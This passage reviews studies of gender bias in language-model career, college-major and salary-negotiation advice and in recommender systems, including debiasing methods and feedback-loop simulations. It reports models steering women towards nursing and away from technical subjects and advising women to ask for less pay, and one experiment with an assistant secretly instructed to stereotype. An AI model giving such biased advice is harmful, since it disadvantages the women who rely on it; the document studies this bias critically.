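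A language model's probabilities can be spread across many careers, and its first choice alone doesn't show this spread or how strongly each career leans towards men's or women's names. *Exposing the Unsaid* (2026) examined how Apertus-8B, a small open model, completed a sentence about what a new graduate wants to become. After women's names, "nurse" had a probability of about 18%, leaving most of the probability to other completions. "Doctor" leaned towards men's names by only 59 to 41.

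Most chatbots give several suggestions, so ranking fields differently for men and women tends to change the bottom of the list rather than the top. Engineering and teaching would both make a list of five for either sex, but a field ranked fifth for men and sixth for women would be suggested only to men. In the Claude example, the first two courses were the same for both students and the last three differed.

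The Italian experiment partly supports this mechanism. When Benedetto and colleagues raised the temperature from 0 to 0.6, the distances between groups' STEM scores fell by 26% on average, but differences in the overall mix of subjects fell by less than 10%. Picking the most likely answer seems to explain part of the gap, but most of it must already be in the probabilities.

### Empathy and the choice of a degree

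Dai, Ma and Wu (2026), in *LLMs Amplify Gendered Empathy Stereotypes and Influence Major and Career Recommendations*, suspected that language models associate women with nursing and men with physics because of a stereotype that women are more empathetic. They wrote twelve one-line stories, such as one about a person who gets upset when someone else cries, and asked both models and people whether the main character was more likely a man or a woman. Their preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Empathic Gender Stereotypes* (2025), reports that six models chose "woman" 91% of the time on average, compared with 55% for 626 Chinese and Western adults.

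This comparison with people covers only the stories, so it can't show that the models' advice is more stereotyped than a human adviser's. It may also overstate how much the beliefs differ. Someone who thinks each character is 60% likely to be a woman, and always gives their best guess, will answer "woman" all twelve times.

Dai and colleagues then asked two models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-chat, to rank 16 degree subjects for a high-school student who was male, female or of unspecified sex. The researchers repeated each request 100 times. The models had rated eight of the subjects, including nursing, education and psychology, as needing a lot of empathy. The eight they rated as needing little were all technical: mathematics, physics, mechanics, automation, astronomy, aeronautics, surveying and mining engineering. The table gives the odds that these technical subjects were ranked higher for a male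 or female student than for a student of unspecified sex.

| Student | English prompt | Chinese prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Male | 2.86 | 2.00 |

In English, a man's odds of a higher ranking were about four times a woman's, and in Chinese they were about five times. Rankings of 16 careers followed a similar pattern.

In English, the models treated a student of unspecified sex much like a woman, and treated men differently. In the Italian study, they treated such a student more like a man. No single default sex seems to explain both results.

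The evidence that empathy causes the difference is weaker than the evidence that the difference exists. The models rated the eight technical subjects as needing little empathy, but many of them are also known for having few women. A model that had learned only which subjects are male-dominated could produce the same rankings. Separating the two explanations would require testing subjects that break the pattern, such as a caring profession in which most workers are men.

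Ranking may also create some of the contrast. When the models scored each subject separately, they rated high-empathy subjects as more suitable for women but no less suitable for men. In a ranking, any subject that moves up pushes another down, so physics can rank lower for women merely because nursing ranks higher.

According to the preprint, China's education ministry has already added AI assistants to an information service that helps applicants choose a university subject.

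### When students describe their interests and skills

The students in the Italian and Chinese tests revealed almost nothing except their sex. Real users usually say more about themselves, and some evidence suggests that these details can outweigh gender. When Due and colleagues tried naming mathematics as a child's favourite subject, all ten of ChatGPT's suggestions were mathematical. They left interests out of their main experiment partly for that reason.

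However, small models' recommendations may not reflect what a student tells them. *Where Should I Study?* (Shailya, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) tested three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters by having them recommend universities and master's programmes to 360 invented students, who varied by gender, income and nationality. Men received more suggestions in engineering and women more in social policy. Women still received many social-policy suggestions when the prompt described an engineering student with a distinction and excellent internships.

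Shailya and colleagues also scored how well the recommended programmes matched the student's field, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

| Model | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.79 | 0.72 |

All three models gave men better-matched advice than they gave women, though men's matches were also far from perfect. These scores depend partly on another language model, which sorted the programmes into five broad fields.

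Two tests of larger models found no clear gender difference in the jobs suggested. In *Gender Bias in Generative AI-assisted Recruitment Processes*, Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT-5 the profiles of 24 young Italian graduates, including a broad field of experience, and asked for one ideal job for each. They ran each profile three times, for a total of 72 answers. Neither job titles (*p* = 0.27) nor industries (*p* = 0.38) differed significantly by gender, but the adjectives did (*p* = 0.002), with more words like "empathetic" for women and "influential" for men.

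That study was too small to show that the model treats men and women equally. If ChatGPT-5 really suggested technical jobs to 50% of men and 30% of women, a test with 36 answers for each sex would miss the difference more than half the time. The answers showed hints of a stereotype, since five of the six human resources suggestions went to women and six of the nine technical and operations suggestions went to men.

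Hossain and colleagues provide stronger evidence. Before their experiment on students, they had Llama 3.3 70B write 800 career plans from short biographies, half with women's names and half with men's. They told it to rely only on the person's experience and skills. It recommended male-dominated jobs to 67.5% of each group. With 400 plans for each sex, a 10-point difference would probably have been visible.

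Gender can therefore stop affecting which job a model suggests. It isn't clear whether the larger model, the fuller biography or the explicit instruction caused the change, because none of these studies varied them separately.

### Advice on negotiating pay

Language models' salary advice differs by gender even when the candidate's qualifications are stated. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026) tested this with 86,000 queries about job negotiations, in which candidates had the same occupation, qualifications and experience and only their gender changed.

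In the first 6,000 queries, candidates stated their gender and asked open questions about jobs as marketing managers, management consultants or computing managers. The model recommended that men ask for $2,408 more on average than women. In the other 80,000, names and pronouns signalled gender, and all four models recommended higher salaries for men. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, at $15,915, and Llama 3.3 70B had the smallest, at $1,594. Born and colleagues warn against relying on the average gap of $5,820, because it depends on how much weight each model receives.

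The models also recommended different priorities. The table gives the odds that a model ranked a term as more important for women than for men.

| Term to negotiate | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Remote or hybrid work | 2.32 |
| Parental leave | 2.26 |
| Flexible hours | 1.61 |
| Salary increases | 0.75 |
| Relocation assistance | 0.63 |
| Stock options or other equity | 0.61 |

None of the candidates had mentioned children. When 500 American adults rated how strongly each term suggests a family's main earner or its main carer, their ratings correlated strongly with the models' gender differences (−0.71, where the sign reflects only the direction of the scales).

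One of the four models was GPT-5.4-mini, which had no significant gender preference when deciding whether to call candidates back for interview. A model can thus pass a test for gender bias in hiring and still advise women to ask for less. This matters for women in STEM because equity can be a large part of pay at technology companies. But Born and colleagues didn't compare the recommendations with what women and men earn or request, so their figures can't show whether the models amplify the pay gap.

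### Are the models predicting what people want?

A defender of these models could say they only predict real preferences. On average, women prefer working with people more than men do, and the difference is large. If a student reveals only her sex, a guess that uses it will be right slightly more often than one that doesn't.

Born and colleagues raise this objection to their own findings and give two answers. First, applying a group's average to someone who has said nothing about herself is statistical discrimination, even if the average is correct. Second, preferences depend on circumstances, and they cite research in which women's and men's preferences for family-friendly terms became more alike when the long-term cost in pay was made obvious.

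Using gender to guess which career someone wants can add very little accuracy. This matters because the first answer won't persuade someone who thinks a good guess is better than none. In the engineering example, suppose the model's probabilities are exactly right and equal numbers of women and men ask for advice. Recommending engineering to men and teaching to women matches the career the person wants 28% of the time, compared with 27.5% for recommending engineering to everyone. The model would gain half a percentage point of accuracy by never recommending engineering to women.

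Predicting what people will choose is also a poor way to advise them. The students in the Italian prompts said they were undecided, and people ask for suggestions partly to hear about options they haven't considered. Prediction is a weak defence of lower salary advice too, since few women would prefer to earn less. A model might be predicting what women usually ask for, but telling them to ask for less would help make that prediction come true.

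The predictions may not be accurate outside Western countries. *Probing Gender Bias in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) had models supply names for people in different academic subjects. In Persian, they gave mostly men's names for engineering, and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave no women's names. The paper contrasts this with its figure of about 70% for women's share of engineering and STEM graduates in Iran. That figure looks too high, since women are the majority of STEM graduates in very few countries. The test also asked for names rather than advice. Still, if women's share in Iran is anywhere near 70%, the models' answers did not reflect what Iranian women choose to study.

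### Comparing the advice with what students choose

None of these studies compared a model's advice with actual enrolment. Benedetto and colleagues say they can't tell whether the models amplify, mirror or reduce the bias of human advisers.

Two of them can be roughly compared with worldwide degree rates. If equal numbers of women and men graduated, and each group chose STEM at its worldwide rate, women would earn 30% of STEM degrees. In the pilot by Due and colleagues, Anna received 40% of the STEM suggestions given to her and John. In Italian, the average STEM score for masculine prompts must have been above about 4, and the average for feminine prompts was at most 1.2 points lower, so feminine prompts received at least 41% of the total STEM score.

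Both figures are closer to half than 30% is, which suggests that the models' advice was less lopsided than students' choices and, on that baseline, would narrow the gap. The comparison is very crude, because it sets Italian degree courses and children's dream jobs against worldwide graduation rates. Lists also tend to look balanced, because a model won't name engineering five times, whereas a student enrols in one subject.

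The conclusion changes if the model's advice to a student is compared with its advice to a student of the other sex who wrote the same words. By that standard, any consistent difference is a fault in the model. A chatbot could be less stereotyped than the world and still give a young woman worse advice than a young man who wrote the same message.

### An experiment with 123 students

Advice can affect the gender gap only if people follow it. Benedetto and colleagues worry that biased recommendations could start a feedback loop. Hossain and colleagues tested whether a biased assistant changes what its users write, which would be an early step in such a loop.

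Hossain and colleagues asked 123 undergraduates to write a career plan for a fictional student after reading a short biography. The biographies came in pairs that differed only in name and pronouns. Some participants had no AI help. Others used Llama 3.3 70B with either neutral instructions or hidden instructions to suggest stereotypically male jobs for men and stereotypically female jobs for women. The researchers then counted how many plans matched the stereotype, meaning that more than 60% of American workers in the recommended job were the same sex as the student.

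| Help | Plans | Matched the stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 45.0% |
| Neutral assistant | 41 | 39.0% |
| Biased assistant | 42 | 71.4% |

The biased assistant changed what students recommended (*p* = 0.024 compared with no AI). Their plans were almost as stereotyped as those the biased model had written by itself, 74.0% of which matched gender stereotypes. Most of the change was in the plans for women. Students with the biased assistant suggested female-typical jobs for 70% of the women, compared with 15% for students with the neutral one. None of the students with the biased assistant reported noticing anything unusual about its suggestions.

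The neutral assistant's rate was lower than the rate without AI, but the difference could easily be chance (*p* = 0.66). Students who used it recommended male-typical jobs to about 60% of each sex. That could help narrow the gap in STEM, or it could just mean that the people in the biographies had technical skills.

The experiment can't show that ordinary chatbots have this effect, because the researchers instructed the biased one to stereotype. Without such instructions, the gap may be too small to change what anyone writes. Participants also had to send the assistant at least three messages, so they couldn't ignore it as a sceptical student might. Almost three-quarters of the participants were men, and all came from one university course.

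They were also choosing for someone else, so they had little to lose by accepting a suggestion that a stranger should become a nurse. A student deciding about her own life knows what she enjoys, has parents and teachers to consult, and will live with the result. She might dismiss the same suggestion, or she might be easier to sway if she already doubted that she belonged in engineering. None of these studies tracked what students chose to study after asking a chatbot for advice.

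## A college-major recommender with gender's influence removed

Software can tailor career advice to a student's sex even when its data doesn't include that sex. Many recommender systems use collaborative filtering, which finds people whose past choices resemble the user's and suggests what those people chose next. If a student likes the same Facebook pages as many nursing students, the system will suggest nursing. But likes also carry information about gender. *Debiasing Career Recommendations with Neural Fair Collaborative Filtering* (Islam, Keya and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the page for Barbie dolls, which probably attracts more women than men and few computer science students. A system that learned both patterns would steer Barbie fans away from computer science, including those who would enjoy it.

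Deleting the gender column from a dataset achieves little when the remaining data reveal gender, and ordinary data do so quite reliably. According to *Recommending with an Agenda* (2013), film ratings alone predict a user's gender with 80% accuracy. Roy, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look on Gender Stereotypes in Movie Recommender Systems*, made such predictions more accurate by adding common stereotypes about who likes which genres. Using data from France's public employment service, Bied, Gaillac and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness in job recommendations*, predicted job seekers' gender with about 88% accuracy from their education, experience and search criteria, such as the occupation and wage they wanted. About half of the job seekers were women, so random guessing would have been right about half the time.

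### Taking gender out of a student's profile

Islam and colleagues built a college-major recommender that tries to correct for gender's influence. They had 5.4 million likes from 29,081 Facebook users, of whom 13,362 had stated a college major. Most people have only one major, which is too little to learn their tastes from, so the system first learns to predict which pages each person likes. This produces a profile of each user, a list of 128 numbers summarising their tastes.

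The first correction changes these profiles. The researchers average the women's profiles and the men's profiles, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction, *v*, that points from the typical man to the typical woman. They then replace each profile *p* with

*p*′ = *p* − (*p* · *v*) *v*.

The product *p* · *v* measures how far a profile leans in that direction, and the formula subtracts that much of *v*. Suppose profiles had two numbers instead of 128, with *v* = (0.6, 0.8) and *p* = (2, 1). Then *p* · *v* = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, and the corrected profile is (2 − 1.2, 1 − 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6), which doesn't lean either way. Karvonen and Marks used nearly the same formula on language models that judged CVs.

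After this step the average woman and the average man have the same profile, but the profiles may still reveal gender. If women scored either very high or very low on some trait and men all scored in the middle, the averages would match, but software could still tell the two groups apart. The step also discards information about some real tastes. If more men than women like machines, the formula removes part of that liking from a woman's profile, even though her liking for machines is a good reason to recommend engineering to her.

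The second correction applies when the system learns to recommend majors. For each major, the researchers compare the average score that the system gives to men with the average it gives to women. They define *ε* as the smallest number for which the ratio of the two averages lies between *e*<sup>−*ε*</sup> and *e*<sup>*ε*</sup>, so equal averages give an *ε* of 0. (The same must hold for the chance of not recommending the major.) The system then learns by minimising

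prediction error + *λ* × average *ε*.

A larger *λ* gives more weight to equal treatment and less to accuracy. Islam and colleagues chose 0.1 after deciding to accept an accuracy loss of up to 2%.

### What the correction cost and what it achieved

To measure accuracy, the researchers mixed each test user's real major with 100 others and checked whether the system ranked the real one in the top ten. Random guessing would succeed about 10% of the time. The last column converts the average *ε* into a typical ratio between the sexes' scores.

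| Version | Real major in top ten | Average *ε* | Ratio (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 55.9% | 0.376 | 1.46 |
| Corrected profiles only | 55.7% | 0.359 | 1.43 |
| Penalty only | 55.6% | 0.314 | 1.37 |
| Both | 55.1% | 0.302 | 1.35 |

The corrections lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, but they removed only part of the difference between the sexes. Most of the improvement came from the penalty. On a second dataset, where the system recommended 17 occupations to people based on films they had rated, correcting the profiles helped more than the penalty did, and the two together cut the average *ε* from 0.188 to 0.083.

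The result for computer science looks much more impressive, although a gender gap may have remained. Women were 27% of the computer science students in the Facebook data and 48% of the people to whom the corrected system recommended computer science as a first choice. But women were also 62% of the users who had stated a major. If the test users had the same mix, men were still about 1.8 times as likely as women to get that recommendation, compared with about 4.4 times as likely to be studying the subject in the original data.

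Women's share can also rise because the system recommends computer science to fewer men. In a simpler version, with no corrections and no separate training on likes, computer science is the third most common recommendation for men. In the corrected version, it isn't in the top ten for either sex, and psychology comes first for both. This may be the same levelling down that affected some of Meta's corrected advertisements. Islam and colleagues don't report how many women were recommended computer science, so it isn't clear whether the correction would send more women into computing.

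### Two versions, 202 students

Several of the same researchers then asked students what they thought of such advice. For *When Biased Humans Meet Debiased AI* (2023), Wang, Wang and colleagues recruited 202 students at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, about half of them women. Each student rated 48 well-known items from Facebook and received three suggested majors.

The researchers randomly assigned women and men to one of two versions of a simpler recommender. The "gender-aware" version learned only from Facebook users of the student's own sex. The "gender-debiased" version learned from both sexes and removed the gender direction from each profile, but had no fairness penalty. The gender-aware version recommended computer science and mechanical engineering only to men. In the debiased version, computer science made up 4.8% of recommendations to one sex and 4.1% to the other.

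Students said whether they would consider each major as a possible career. A "yes" counted as 1, "I don't know" as 0.5 and "no" as 0. The gender-aware version averaged 0.372 and the debiased version 0.279, a statistically significant difference (*p* < 0.01). Students were also slightly less keen to use the debiased version again, but that difference was not significant.

Wang and colleagues think the students' own biases are part of the reason. They had asked each student whether they thought women or men dominated the suggested major.

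| Student's view of the major | Average acceptance |
|---|---|
| Dominated by the student's own sex | 0.364 |
| Neither, or don't know | 0.342 |
| Dominated by the other sex | 0.230 |

Men accounted for nearly all of this pattern. Their acceptance was 0.467 for majors they saw as male and 0.145 for those they saw as female, while women accepted both kinds about equally. The researchers suggest that women have more reason to consider male-dominated careers, which often have higher pay and status. Suh's experiments similarly found that men avoid "feminine" occupations more than women avoid "masculine" ones. So although students preferred the stereotyped version overall, the study provides no evidence that women reject a subject because they associate it with men.

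The explanation also accounts for little of the difference between the versions. Students saw 25% of the debiased version's suggestions as dominated by the other sex, compared with 15% for the gender-aware version. Moving 10% of suggestions from the top row of the table to the bottom row would lower average acceptance by 0.1 × (0.364 − 0.230), or about 0.013. The actual difference was 0.093, about seven times as large.

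Part of the rest may be unrelated to gender. Wang and colleagues also dropped a term that favours popular majors from the debiased version, so it may have suggested more obscure subjects.

Neither version seems to have matched people to majors well. Wang and colleagues tested both on Facebook users with known majors, using a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when the real major ranks closer to the top. For the top three suggestions, the gender-aware version scored 0.0016 and the debiased version 0.0024. Listing the 1,380 majors in random order would score about 0.0015 (calculated from the published formula). The researchers are right that the correction did not reduce accuracy, but the gender-aware version was barely more accurate than random order. It is still unknown how students would respond to good advice with gender's influence removed.

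Many participants had also settled on a subject, and a quarter were graduate students. In a follow-up survey, 20 of them rated ways to make debiased suggestions more acceptable. They favoured having the system explain how it deals with bias (4.20 out of 5) or offer the suggested subject as a minor (4.10). Success stories about people of their own sex scored only 3.30. These ratings are a very small group's opinions about what would persuade them, and nobody tested whether any of these approaches works.

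### Does acceptance mean the advice was good?

A man may turn down nursing because he knows he would dislike it, or because he thinks of nurses as women and has never considered it. His answer is "no" in both cases, so a company that trained its recommender to maximise acceptance would stop suggesting nursing to men and would have figures showing that its users were happier.

Economists who study job recommendations face a similar problem. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (Bied, Caillou and colleagues, 2026) treats the value of a vacancy as depending on how much the job seeker would like the job and on their chance of getting it. An application shows that the expected gain was worth the effort of applying, but not how large that gain was. Software that ranks jobs by predicted applications can therefore put them in the wrong order.

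In practice the error seems modest. The researchers ran two randomised experiments with French job seekers, and an algorithm based on predicted applications did almost as well as one designed to approximate the ideal ranking. People's behaviour may thus be a fair guide to what they want. But this way of measuring welfare takes their present preferences as given. If a woman undervalues engineering jobs because she expects not to fit in, the ideal ranking will place those jobs low for her.

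Following people after they receive a suggestion would be more informative. In a randomised experiment, Belot and colleagues suggested alternative occupations to job seekers. Among unemployed people whose usual occupations offered poor prospects, employment, hours and income were 5% to 6% higher after 18 months. A survey also found that people who received suggestions went into more diverse occupations. People can evidently benefit from a suggestion they weren't looking for. No comparable study has followed students to see whether they took up a STEM subject suggested by a corrected recommender, finished the degree and were glad they did.

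Changing what the system asks about can also change women's share, without deleting gender from a profile. Many career questionnaires match people to jobs by interests alone, on which women and men differ greatly on average. *Rethinking STEM Career Guidance*, a 2026 conference paper, tested 758 American adults and found that more women counted as a good fit for a range of STEM occupations when the match used skills or personality instead of interests or knowledge. Being a good fit by those measures doesn't mean that they would want the jobs.

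### A recommender trained on real hires

The French employment data allow a comparison that the American studies lack, between a system's recommendations and the jobs people really got. Bied and colleagues examined a recommender in their 2023 paper that had learned from 241,715 hires and had no access to job seekers' gender. (The employment service was not using it to advise anyone at the time.)

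The system's top suggestion was in a male-dominated occupation 41 percentage points less often for women than for men. An occupation counted as male-dominated if women were under 20% of those looking for work in it. Most of the 41-point difference came from what people were looking for and were qualified to do. Among broadly comparable job seekers, after controlling for search criteria and qualifications, the difference was 3.3 points.

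For people who found a job during the test period, the researchers compared the recommendations with the hires, using the same controls. Women were 14.1 percentage points less likely than men to be hired into a male-dominated occupation, and 5.8 points less likely to have one as their top recommendation. On this measure, the system reduced the gap in its own training data. The gender differences in pay and permanent contracts were also smaller in the recommendations than in the hires (about 0.5% versus 1% for pay, and 2.7 versus 3.4 points for permanent contracts), but neither reduction was statistically significant.

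Bied and colleagues then tried to remove gender altogether with an adversary, a second program that predicts each person's gender from the recommender's internal profile. Training penalizes the recommender when the adversary predicts well, so the recommender learns profiles that reveal less about gender. At the strongest setting, the adversary's accuracy fell from 85% to 53%, no better than guessing "woman" every time.

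Without any controls, the difference in male-dominated recommendations fell from 23.6 points to 4.7 among comparable people who had found jobs. The correction also made the suggestions less accurate. The job a person got was among the top 20 suggestions 36.6% of the time for women before the correction and 34.8% after it, compared with 33.3% and 32.0% for men. Accuracy therefore fell slightly more for women than for men, although the change was meant to treat them equally. The lower accuracy isn't necessarily a fault, because the test counts a suggestion as correct only if it matches a past hire, and employers' prejudices may have influenced some of those hires.

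### Would an uncorrected system widen the gap over time?

Many critics of AI argue that small biases grow. The Gender Equity Policy Institute's *How AI Fails Women* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which biased output "becomes part of the data on which the next model trains". Whether this widens a gap depends mostly on how many people's choices the system determines.

Suppose women are 25% of a field, which gives odds of one woman to three men, or 1/3. A recommender learns from the people in the field, and each new version divides women's odds by 1.2. This is a selection-rate ratio of 0.83, close to that of Jobindex's recruiters. If the system determines every choice, one round lowers the odds to 0.278 and women's share to 21.7%. The next version learns from this new mix and divides the odds by 1.2 again.

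Now suppose that the system drives only 30% of choices and that the other 70% of entrants are always 25% women. If *s* is women's share in one round, their share in the next is

0.7 × 25% + 0.3 × *s* / (*s* + 1.2 × (1 − *s*)).

The table also includes two cases in between.

| Choices the system drives | After 1 round | After 2 | After 3 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7% | 18.8% | 16.2% | 0% |
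| 90% | 22.1% | 19.7% | 17.8% | 10.6% |
| 60% | 23.0% | 22.0% | 21.4% | 20.7% |
| 30% | 24.0% | 23.8% | 23.7% | 23.7% |

At 30%, the loop lowers women's share by little more than one percentage point and then stops, because independent choices keep pulling the share back towards 25%. The runaway decline happens only if almost nobody chooses independently. But real choices may be less independent than this assumes. If women avoid fields with few women, as the Emory experiments suggest, a fall in the share would also discourage some women who never used the system.

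The decline also requires every new version to be more lopsided than its training data. A system that reflected its data exactly would leave the share at 25%. One that multiplied women's odds by 1.2 would raise it to 28.6%, 32.4% and 36.5% over three successive versions if it drove every choice. Most of the language models that compare CVs favour women, so a feedback loop built on them could narrow the gap in engineering.

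### Simulations and a six-week test

The best-known simulation of such a loop that compares men and women is in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2020). It started with a million film ratings by 4,331 men and 1,709 women. In each of 20 rounds, an algorithm recommended films, simulated users picked some of them, more often those near the top of the list, and the picks were added to the data for the next round.

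Women's profiles moved further from their original tastes than men's did with all three algorithms tested. Mansoury and colleagues reasonably describe this as bias against the minority, since the system served women's own tastes less and less well. But the difference between women's and men's recorded tastes shrank considerably, because men had supplied three-quarters of the ratings and the algorithms recommended popular films to everyone.

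Career recommendations might not behave the same way. A film fan can rate hundreds of films, while most students choose one major. Women were also the majority in the Facebook data on majors. In addition, the simulated users never looked for a film themselves, which corresponds to the 100% row of the table.

Testing a recommender only on past data can miss the feedback loop that forms when people follow its recommendations. *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation* (2026) simulated recommendations of places to visit, using real data on people's movements. In the simulation, the algorithm that scored best on past visits led to the most income segregation once people followed its suggestions. The accuracy tests of the college-major recommenders also used only past choices.

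Zhang and Kuhn (2025) came closest to measuring the loop in *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems*. They created pairs of fictitious job seekers, identical except for their stated gender and a matching name, on China's four largest job boards. The boards recommended mostly the same jobs to both, with 87.6% of the advertisements in common, and the jobs recommended to women paid only 0.2% less. The advertisements recommended to women also contained slightly more stereotypically feminine wording, such as requests for patience or beauty.

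The fictitious job seekers then applied repeatedly to the top ten jobs on their lists over six weeks, and Zhang and Kuhn recorded how the recommendations changed. The share of recommended jobs that only one member of a pair saw rose from about 7% to 18%. But of the differences in the jobs' characteristics, only the difference in feminine wording grew. Some of that growth may have come from recruiters, whose reactions to a profile also seem to affect what the boards recommend. Real job seekers don't apply to everything at the top of a list, so their recommendations would probably diverge more slowly.

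Zhang and Kuhn point out that such systems can make women and men appear to choose different jobs when they are partly seeing different ones. A later version of the software could learn that false preference from the application records. Their test was too short to show this, and it tracked changes in individual users' recommendations, not the effects of a job board retraining its software on millions of people's choices.

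Nobody appears to have measured a feedback loop in STEM careers. To measure one, a researcher would need data on what a system recommended, what people then chose, and how the recommendations changed after retraining. The researcher would also need a comparison group of similar people who hadn't used the system. Even Jobindex's records can't show such a loop, because the company didn't retrain its model during the study.
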